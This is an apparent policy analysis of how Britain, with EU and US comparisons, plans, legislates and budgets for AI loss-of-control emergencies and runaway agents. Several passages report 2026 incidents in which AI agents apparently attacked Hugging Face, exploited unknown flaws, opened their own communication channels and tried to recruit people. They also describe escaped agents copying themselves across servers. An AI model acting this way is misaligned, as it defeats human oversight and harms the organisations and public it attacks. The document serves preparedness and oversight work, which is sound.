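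In its preparedness strategy of March 2025, the Commission takes an all-hazards approach and promises a comprehensive EU-level assessment of risks and threats to supplement national reports. That assessment could include a failure that starts with one AI supplier and reaches hospitals in ten countries on the same day, which no single national assessment would describe well.

The EU addresses loss of control most explicitly in its rules for AI companies. The code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a risk that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties fall on the developer, both before and after it releases a model. The code does not give regional emergency planners a scenario to plan for or instructions for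 responding if a developer's precautions fail.

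## From classification to plans: owners, exercises and emergency powers

A government can list a risk, and even give it a high score, without being ready for it. For a sudden emergency, being ready means having six things:

- a named owner, who answers for the preparations and leads the response;
- a scenario detailed enough to show what the country would need;
- a response plan, so that people know who does what and in which order;
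- powers, meaning the legal authority to carry out the plan;
- an exercise, in which the people involved rehearse the plan and find its faults;
- a way to detect the event early enough for the plan to be useful.

Emergency planners can't take it for granted that an AI incident will be detected, as they often can with a flood or a power cut. A week after an attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI found out that its agents had probably carried it out.

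### Who plans for emergencies in Britain

The COBR Directorate, part of the Cabinet Office, runs the whole system. The government formed it in 2025 by merging the team that worked on long-term resilience with the unit that managed crises. Lead government departments still plan for the risks they own.

The Cabinet Office shares the lead in whole-society emergencies and has written this role into its crisis manual, the Amber Book. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) gave the example of a national power outage. The energy department would concentrate on helping the electricity system operator restore power. Other departments would look after their own sectors, such as hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate the response. Officials have written an internal plan like this for each catastrophic risk, with rough thresholds for when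 the Cabinet Office takes charge.

Many of these preparations depend on the scored assessment. Officials check the country's response capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios. They prioritize a risk for a national exercise if, for example, its assessed impact rises sharply. Panels of outside experts will examine preparations for the whole-system crises with the highest impact.

None of these procedures has an obvious way to include a risk without a score or a worst case. Labelling AI a chronic risk therefore makes rehearsals and outside scrutiny less likely, unless the classified assessment already has an AI scenario.

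### What the Resilience Action Plan promises

The Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 has three aims: to keep assessing the country's resilience, to help the whole of society prepare, and to strengthen the public bodies that respond to emergencies. In its 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office made much firmer promises about other subjects than about AI.

| Subject | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
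| Home defence | National exercise, from local responders up to ministers | 2027 |
| Energy | Resilience strategy | 2026 |
| Transport | Resilience strategy | 2026 |
| Pandemics | Report on the national exercise held in 2025 | Winter 2026 |
| Emergency law | Review of the Civil Contingencies Act | March 2027 |
| AI | "Continue to explore the challenges" | None |

The commitment on AI comes at the end of a single paragraph that also covers other new technology. Officials name no department, deadline or exercise in it. They have checked how ready local areas are for more than a dozen kinds of problem, including fuel shortages, cyber attacks and floods, but not for AI failures.

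AI's classification as a chronic risk doesn't fully explain this. Biodiversity loss is also a chronic risk, and the government followed its published assessment of it with a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning. Officials could do something similar for AI without reclassifying it.

Setting a date does not guarantee that the government will meet it. The government promised a pandemic strategy for autumn 2025 and published it in March 2026. It also promised new guidance on what it expects of lead departments by the end of 2025, then moved the date to autumn 2026. Even so, the dates let anyone see that these documents were late, which isn't possible with a promise to "explore".

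The 2027 exercise will probably involve hundreds of officials. It is part of the Home Defence Programme, in which the armed forces and civilian departments plan together for international hostilities. Departments are also updating their "War Books", the protocols for a conflict or a threat to the UK mainland.

Organisers could easily include AI as an amplifier, for instance by having a hostile state use it to attack the power grid. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November 2026 that the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The centre thought China was probably the best equipped to carry one out.

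An exercise like that would be good practice for restoring electricity or running a hospital on paper records, but much poorer practice for dealing with a runaway agent, which may have no government behind it to deter or negotiate with.

### The measures of autumn 2026

In March 2026 Narayan said the government would legislate on AI where there was evidence of serious gaps. The government's position changed quickly after the summer's incidents, and by September it had committed money to building an "agentic AI incident response capability", according to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026).

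In the same statement, he argued that existing good practice, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also told Parliament that all the affected organisations had met their countries' cyber security standards. Together, these claims suggest that the important failures lay with the people running the agents, and that a company could meet its regulator's requirements and still find someone else's agent in its systems.

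The government's own AI Security Institute was one of the organisations running agents. After detecting its incident, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access to its tests. Its direct experience of stopping an agent is useful to people writing a response plan, but it also has an interest in how they interpret its mistake.

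On 12 October the government announced a wider set of measures, some much firmer than others, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said it would extend two pilots that had used AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its computer systems. The AI Security Institute was already testing the latest models and was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

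Other measures were only possibilities. Ministers would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control, and "look at" how to identify and report near misses. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the government was planning changes to legislation, which is somewhat firmer than ministers had promised.

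Officials acknowledged in the announcement that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the major incidents governments are designed to handle, and that the response would need new expertise and capabilities. This is a reason to doubt that the all-hazards approach is enough. If an agent can move from one hospital supplier to the next in an hour, deciding that afternoon which department leads would be too late.

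Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the government had promised very little. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, she said the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The government was only considering incident reporting, and even that might apply only to the operators of essential services, as the "victims", rather than to AI companies.

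Polo is right about the law, and the point about victims is especially damaging. A hospital can report that somebody broke into its network but may not know that the intruder was an AI agent or whose it was. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and a reporting duty on Hugging Face alone would not have revealed whose agents were responsible.

Her objection applies less to the work on incident response. Officials don't need a new law to decide whom to phone, which systems to disconnect and when to call ministers. They do need to finish and test that work, and the government set no date for either.

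In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the task to factory reform. He said early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. That changed in 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate, initially with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He presented the AI Security Institute, which has more than a hundred technical experts, as the kind of expertise the state needs today. The comparison also helps his critics, because the factory inspectors had laws to enforce, while the institute still depends heavily on the cooperation of AI companies.

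By 30 November the government had moved further on committees and cyber security than on loss of control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a new AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by the prime minister, and promises to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. The Bill would require serious cyber attacks to be reported within 24 hours and would cover data centres. The government announced no amendment on loss of control. Its only amendment was a commitment to review whether the rules should also cover government services, such as the benefits system that attackers had just hit.

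LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham told MPs the government had been "prepared for this scenario" when it took the benefits department's services offline. That is plausible for an attack on a single department, because there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. At the same hearing, he read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this.

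### The checklist applied to loss of control

Measured against the six requirements, public preparations for loss of control are far behind those for a pandemic.

| Requirement | Pandemic | Loss of control, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Health department, with the Cabinet Office | Several bodies with related jobs; no lead department announced |
| Scenario | Published | Unpublished, in the AI risk register |
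| Response plan | Plans for different routes of infection | In development |
| Powers | Public health law | General emergency law, if the incident qualifies |
| Exercise | National exercise in 2025 | None announced |
| Detection | Disease surveillance | Model tests and reports from companies |

Responsibility is split among too many people. Narayan has a seat at the cabinet table, and the prime minister chairs the new committee. In July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a separate taskforce under Lord Vallance, which leads wider work on AI. The National Cyber Security Centre has expertise in intrusions, and the AI Security Institute in models.

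The government hasn't said publicly which of them would have to find a runaway system and stop it. The Cabinet Committee could decide this in one meeting, but it would be a poor choice for the job itself because ministers can't spend hours tracing an agent through a cloud provider's servers.

An exercise is probably the easiest item on the list to add, because it doesn't require a new law or agreement on how likely loss of control is. The national exercise programme proposed in 2025 has a large exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, so there are several opportunities to hold one. The 2025 pandemic exercise, PEGASUS, had three main days and involved ministries, the devolved governments, local forums, businesses and charities.

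Officials could start by running a smaller exercise with an AI company to find out whether the company can stop all copies of an agent at once, and who there can give the order.

Detection will be harder to improve, because much of the evidence is on the developers' computers. The government can learn about a model's abilities by testing it before release, but those tests can't show what thousands of copies are doing months later. Burnham wants an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly, and he plans to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Until governments agree on such a rule, or Parliament passes its own, officials may not learn that a system has escaped until its victims report it.

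### Whether an AI incident is an emergency in law

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the main British law on emergencies. It requires councils, emergency services and other local responders to assess risks and make plans. It also lets ministers make temporary regulations in the most serious emergencies.

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare covers death, illness, injury, homelessness and damage to property, as well as disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

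An AI incident can meet this definition. An agent that locked hundreds of hospitals out of their records would disrupt health services, and a faulty model that stopped most card payments for a week would disrupt the supply of money. The Act is easier to apply to a misaligned agent than the risk assessment method is, because ministers wouldn't have to decide whether anyone, or anything, had intended the harm. The event can also begin outside the UK.

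Many AI problems would not qualify. The intrusion into Hugging Face caused no serious damage to welfare in Britain. False videos before an election could do lasting harm to democracy, but they would meet the definition only if they led to violence or disrupted a listed service. Gradual, passive loss of control might eventually threaten serious damage, but it would be hard to show that it required emergency regulations on any particular day.

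The most difficult case is a system that has escaped and copied itself widely but hasn't yet harmed anyone. The Act covers threats as well as actual damage, and ministers can make regulations when an emergency is about to occur, but they would need evidence that serious damage was close. If experts disagreed about what the system would do next, ministers might have to wait until it attacked something, by which time it could be much harder to remove.

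Even when an incident qualifies, ministers must show that emergency regulations are necessary and urgent and that existing law isn't adequate. Parliament has to approve the regulations, and they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers could probably order a British data centre to disconnect its machines, but they couldn't enforce the same order in Virginia or Singapore, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

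The emergency powers also come too late to help with detection, because ministers can't use them in ordinary times to make developers keep records or report near misses. During Covid-19 the government relied on public health law and a new Act instead of these powers, but no equivalent body of law exists for a runaway AI system. The review of the Civil Contingencies Act due in March 2027 is an obvious opportunity to examine whether that Act would work for one. The Cabinet Office has already invited views from people who work in emergency planning and intends to look for "targeted changes".

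### A high rank and a bad plan

Before Covid-19, Britain's health department owned the risk of a pandemic, and officials had written a scenario and a strategy and held exercises. The Covid-19 Inquiry nevertheless concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The Inquiry found that planners had relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic. The only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was too inflexible for a different disease, and the government largely abandoned it once Covid-19 arrived. Planners had also concentrated on coping with mass illness and death, and had done much less to prevent the disease from spreading. As a result, the country had no system ready to test, trace and isolate people on the scale it needed.

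Other failures had little to do with the choice of disease. Responsibility was spread across so many committees and agencies that the Inquiry had trouble mapping them. Officials failed to act on much of what they learned from exercises. Ministers received too narrow a range of scientific advice and didn't challenge it enough. Planners paid too little attention to people who were already vulnerable.

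The high rank given to pandemics did at least lead to a plan, and several of the Inquiry's criticisms would also apply to preparations for AI. All-hazards plans do not cover finding the copies of an AI system and cutting off its access to computers, which would be the equivalent of testing and tracing in a pandemic. Britain's many AI bodies could also become as confusing as the old pandemic committees.

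Officials would need several AI scenarios to avoid repeating the influenza mistake, and Narayan's September statement gives some idea of the range. The summer's agents exploited an unknown software flaw, opened their own communication channels and, in some cases, tried to get people to act for them.

Since the Inquiry, the UK Government and the Royal Academy of Engineering have started to develop a pilot that looks at both the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them. This could suit AI quite well, because even before officials agree on how likely a fast-moving agent is, they could ask whether anyone can trace and stop it.

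The Inquiry also recommended an independent statutory body for preparedness. The Cabinet Office piloted its own independent panels in December 2025, but they may never review a plan for AI if they examine only whole-system risks in the scored assessment.

### An American proposal

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, is the fullest comparable proposal for the United States. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published it in November 2025, well before the Hugging Face incident. It calls for the federal government to develop the ability to notice new AI risks, change policy quickly and respond to incidents.

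They address their argument to an administration that worries about overregulation. They accept that early rules will have to rely partly on projections, because AI changes faster than governments usually make policy. But they think waiting for full evidence would be worse, since safeguards take time to develop. They also warn that an AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power, so they see preparing for an accident as a way to protect the industry as well as the public.

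Most of the checklist appears in their nine recommendations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, would become the lead agency for AI risks. Better protection for whistleblowers would help officials detect problems. AI companies would help update the federal cyber agency's instructions for responding to incidents and would join regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency. A formal review would follow each serious incident.

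Two of the recommendations would be particularly useful in Britain. Egan and colleagues want officials to prepare policies for AI scenarios, so that the government can act quickly if one occurs, and to plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. A British government that wasn't ready to impose duties on developers could still draft them now and say what would trigger them, such as a company hiding a serious incident. This would meet part of Polo's objection, although the duties wouldn't bind developers until they were triggered.

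The proposal is weaker on powers during an emergency. None of the nine recommendations would directly authorize an official to order a company to shut down a system, though advance planning might lead to such a power. A testing body might also struggle as the lead agency, because people who are good at evaluating models may have no experience running an emergency response. Britain would face the same problem if it gave the whole job to the AI Security Institute.

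Egan and colleagues also advise working with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen. British planners would need contacts in those countries too. If an agent disrupting hospitals in Leeds was running on servers in Shanghai, the fastest way to stop it might be to call a Chinese official whom both governments had agreed on in advance as the contact for such incidents.

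## From classification to money

Choosing a contact in Shanghai costs almost nothing, but a team that can trace a runaway agent at night needs salaries and equipment. In theory, the national assessment should help ministers decide whether to pay for such a team. The Cabinet Office says it assesses the country's resilience to "target interventions and resources".

The published figures give little sign that a risk's place in the register determines its budget. Ministers announced the main biosecurity programmes after Covid-19 and raised spending on AI after the incidents of summer 2026.

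### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be a spending decision in which ministers cite the assessment as their reason. Later documents are weaker evidence, because people who have already spent the money will quote any official document that helps justify it. UKRI's *SWIMMR Evaluation Final Report* (2026) evaluates a British programme to improve forecasts of space weather, meaning solar flares and similar events that can disrupt satellites, aircraft and power grids. It says that the 2025 register classifies severe space weather as a top-tier risk, which makes investment "essential". This supports the spending after the fact but doesn't show that the classification led anyone to approve it.

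Timing is another way to check whether scores affect spending. If spending on a risk rises soon after its score does, and no disaster happens in between, the score is a plausible cause. The loss of drinking water is a nearly ideal case, because its impact score went from 1 to 5 without a British water disaster. But officials published the new score only in July 2026, and there has been just one Budget since, so the test depends on what the government spends on emergency water supplies over the next few years.

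The government has promised hundreds of millions of pounds for AI, which has no public risk score. This suggests that budgets don't follow the grid closely, since an unscored risk would otherwise get very little.

A disaster can raise both a risk's score and its budget, which complicates all these comparisons. The two would then rise together even if no minister had looked at the grid.

### Space weather, the best case for the register

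Severe space weather has been on the register since 2011, according to *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Britain has had no space weather disaster since then, so a disaster at home can't explain the funding that followed.

The National Audit Office's *Government has more to do to boost the UK’s resilience* puts spending on the Met Office's space weather centre at about £6.7 million in 2025/26. The government has also committed around £300 million to Vigil, a European Space Agency mission. The auditors say that this investment came after the risk entered the register, but not that the register caused it. Ministers may also have wanted a share in a European space project for scientific or industrial reasons.

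Officials can at least compare the spending with a 2022 estimate that put the economic cost of a severe event at £9 billion. The auditors consider that figure uncertain, but a minister can still use it to ask whether £300 million is too much or too little. Nobody can make the same comparison for AI, because the published AI entry gives no worst-case scenario or cost.

Nobody in government seems to have set an overall budget for the risk of space weather. The 2021 space weather strategy made 12 commitments without estimating what any of them would cost. According to New Power's *Government could do more to prepare for space weather effects, says NAO*, the government doesn't know how much it spends on the risk in total. Without that figure, ministers can hardly be matching spending to the risk's score.

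Most of the identified money also went into forecasting storms, while preparations to respond to them lagged. The science ministry formally took over coordination in December 2025, 14 years after the risk entered the register. Two months later it asked other departments for updated response plans, and the government still hasn't run a full simulation with local responders.

Better forecasts don't make up for this. The Met Office can warn of geomagnetic storms, which threaten power grids, 18 hours to four days ahead. But it can accurately estimate a storm's intensity only about half an hour before the storm arrives, which leaves very little time for decisions that nobody has rehearsed.

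### Biological risk

In July 2026 the government announced more than £2.8 billion for biological risk, Defence Online reported. About £1 billion is for health protection measures that support the new pandemic strategy, and £1.83 billion pays for a network of national biosecurity centres. The government presented both as part of its work under the 2023 Biological Security Strategy.

Pandemics had been near the top of the government's list for years before Covid-19. That high rank was not enough to release money on this scale, or ministers could have announced these programmes a decade earlier. The Cabinet Office links the priority it gives to biological security to the findings and lessons of the pandemic, and does not cite a change in the score.

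The National Audit Office's *Confessions of a risk manager* recalls the office's finding that the government had not fully implemented lessons that would have helped it prepare for a pandemic like Covid-19. So before 2020 ministers had a high risk score, a plan and a list of known faults, but they didn't do enough until Covid-19 arrived.

The assessment can still help a finance minister decide what to buy, even though Covid-19 may explain why the government provided the money. The pandemic scenario, for example, helps planners decide how many hospital beds and how much protective equipment to pay for. The July announcement gave no comparable total from before 2020, so it isn't clear how much spending has risen.

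Some funding is explicitly tied to resilience documents, but the sums are far smaller. The culture ministry is awarding up to £2.5 million to support voluntary organisations in England between October 2026 and March 2029, in line with the Resilience Action Plan. Another £3.5 million in 2026/27 goes to five areas testing stronger local resilience forums. The same progress report has a paragraph on AI, with no funding attached.

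### What Britain spends on AI

The AI Security Institute has the main budget for testing advanced AI. The science ministry, DSIT, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million over the four years (DSIT, 2025). The ministry said the funding was "to maintain current operations". The plan cut the institute's cash budget by 9% in 2026/27 and then held it flat, so inflation would have reduced its real value further.

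Ministers had agreed the £240 million in the Spending Review of June 2025. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the money came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for getting more economic benefit from AI. The institute's share was 12%. A new unit to build up Britain's own AI industry was to get up to £500 million, about twice as much as the institute.

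The Budget of October 2026 changed this plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, along with new money for cyber defence and biosecurity. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

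| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, existing plan | £240 million, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Maintain current operations |
| AI Security Institute, Budget 2026 | £120 million | Test new systems and develop technical standards |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigate and respond to rogue-agent incidents |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences |
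| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detect biological threats and develop countermeasures |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million over three years | Study the effects on jobs, productivity and growth |

The Treasury announcement gives no time period for the extra £120 million. If the institute spends it all by 2029/30, its total for the four years will be £360 million, 50% more than originally planned.

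techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by a trade association for technology companies, counts more than £415 million for AI security in the Budget. Its list omits the unit for rogue agents, which would bring the total to about £455 million. But £165 million of this is for biosecurity, and much of that would be just as useful against a natural outbreak. The new laboratory will use AI to look for biological threats, and another £65 million will go to surveillance and medical countermeasures. A government could reasonably count this as spending on pandemics, which shows how easily the choice of label can change the apparent size of an AI safety budget.

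The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their AI models. These credits don't count as government spending, and they can pay for computing but not for laboratory staff or vaccine stocks.

### Testing models and responding to an emergency

The AI Security Institute's funding pays mainly for finding out what models can do. That work is useful in an emergency, since people who have studied a model should have some idea how it might behave. But an emergency response also needs staff on call at night, contacts at cloud companies and people who can trace copies of an agent across several networks. The institute could hire such people, but the Treasury describes the new money as support for testing, research and standards.

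The £40 million for the new unit is the only item in the table intended specifically for responding to runaway agents. The government had already promised a response capability, which now has a name and a budget. The unit is an obvious candidate to lead the search for an escaped system, but the description of its job doesn't specify whether it would have authority over the health or energy department during simultaneous emergencies.

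If the institute's budget reaches £360 million, it will be nine times the unit's. The biosecurity centres will cost about 46 times as much as the unit. The unit's budget is less small than these ratios suggest, because tracing software is much cheaper than building laboratories. If each specialist costs £150,000 a year, including overheads, the unit's £40 million would employ about 65 people for four years. A team of that size might handle one difficult incident well but struggle with five at once.

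The table also leaves out general emergency spending, such as the cost of hospital generators and of restoring water companies' systems after a cyber attack. This spending doesn't appear in any AI budget. It would reduce the damage from a runaway agent, but it doesn't fund stopping the agent.

The two cyber programmes fall somewhere between testing and response. If a water company learns about a weakness from the new centre and fixes it, AI agents and criminals both have one fewer way in. The spending is probably good value whichever turns out to be the greater danger.

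### Why the AI money came when it did

AI's place in the register can't explain the creation of the AI Security Institute. The institute opened three months after AI first appeared in the register in August 2023, but it grew out of a taskforce on foundation models that the entry already described. The entry and the institute both seem to have come from that year's surge of political interest in AI.

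The later changes in the institute's budget are even harder to attribute to the register. The government classed AI as a chronic risk both when it planned to cut the budget in 2025 and when it found another £120 million in 2026, so the classification can't explain why it changed its mind. The lack of a score doesn't seem to have prevented the increase either.

The number of incidents did change. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes the new funding in the context of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put governments under pressure to act. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Treasury announced its package two days later. Officials could hardly have designed a £70 million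 centre in that time, so the summer's incidents explain the funding better than the PHP flaws do.

Lobbying may have helped too. techUK had asked for more money for the institute in its pre-Budget submission, and it welcomed the £120 million as a win. Apart from any concern about losing control of AI agents, techUK's members have commercial reasons to want a respected testing body in Britain.

The Treasury gave mostly economic reasons for the security package. It argued that Britain will get the benefits of AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. It also wanted to give investors the confidence to build in Britain. It did not cite the National Risk Register or the Chronic Risks Analysis as a reason for the package.

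There is a stronger case that the register influenced the cyber funding. In July 2026 the government added attacks on water companies, data centres and police systems to the register, and three months later it funded a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Officials who had just written those scenarios may well have used them in discussions with the Treasury. But the attack on Hugging Face also happened in July, so the dates alone can't separate its effect from that of the new entries.

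An acute entry for loss of control might still have led to earlier funding for a response. If one had existed before the 2025 Spending Review, its lead department could have asked for a small response team and used the published scenario to support the request. The Treasury might have refused, since governments underfunded pandemic preparations for years despite a much better-known scenario. But without a lead department or a scenario, it's hard to see who would have made the request.

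American spending also fits poorly with the idea that formal assessment brings money. Congress has required an assessment of catastrophic risks from emerging technologies since 2022, and the one RAND completed explicitly covered AI. Yet the American counterpart of Britain's institute gets only $10 million a year, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. Britain's institute had £66 million in 2025/26, more than six times as much. This is weak evidence, because the column isn't an official account and other American agencies may also spend money on AI safety, but it suggests that a country can have a strong legal duty to assess a risk and a small budget for examining it.

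### Whether risk managers influence decisions

Ministers might use risk assessments in ways that a Budget speech doesn't show. The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government* (2026), published on 18 November, examined central government bodies' skills and systems for managing risk, their culture and leadership, and how they use risk management when making decisions. The auditors also polled risk professionals. They did not assess whether government spending on risk management was good value for money.

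The number of chief risk officers in government has more than doubled in a decade, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports, but 58% of risk professionals polled said that colleagues usually brought them in too late to shape decisions. Only 47% said that their organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept, informs its decisions. Risk professionals have an interest in saying that they should be consulted sooner, so the 58% figure is better evidence of their frustration than of bad decisions.

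The auditors' own finding carries more weight. They found "limited evidence" that input from risk professionals had changed major decisions or an organisation's direction. Some influence would be hard for an auditor to see, because a good adviser may persuade colleagues to drop a bad idea before anyone writes it down. But the auditors also gave a plausible reason for the lack of influence: the leaders of risk teams are often too junior to attend the meetings where senior officials decide.

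Knowing about a risk often wasn't enough to get it under control. In June 2026 most respondents said that most of their organisation's main risks were outside its own limits. Likely reasons included old technology and a shortage of specialists. The British Library had recognised the danger of giving more outside suppliers access to its computer systems, but attackers got in before it made its planned changes.

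The percentages come from a poll about departmental risk teams, so they can't be used to estimate how often ministers ignore the grid in the national assessment. The study mainly covers risks to public bodies' own work, such as fraud, staff shortages and failed projects, although the auditors include pandemics and other emergencies among the risks facing government. National risks also get more senior attention. The Cabinet Office coordinates the assessment, and ministers take part in exercises for the worst emergencies.

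The findings about how departments work are more relevant, because the same departments own the national risks. A department that scores a danger highly still has to fund preparations from a budget that also pays for everyday services. If its risk team is too junior to influence how that budget is spent, a high score in a national document may do little to get preparations funded. The National Audit Office found that most of the recent progress had been in tools, frameworks and processes, and that departments still needed to make risk part of how they set priorities and allocate resources.

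It also found large differences in how well organisations manage risks that cross their boundaries, which is a particular problem for AI. If the new agentic unit discovered that a company supplying software to hospitals had no way to shut out a runaway agent, it could report the weakness. But the health department or the hospitals would probably have to pay for a replacement, and they would be weighing that against spending on doctors, nurses and new equipment.
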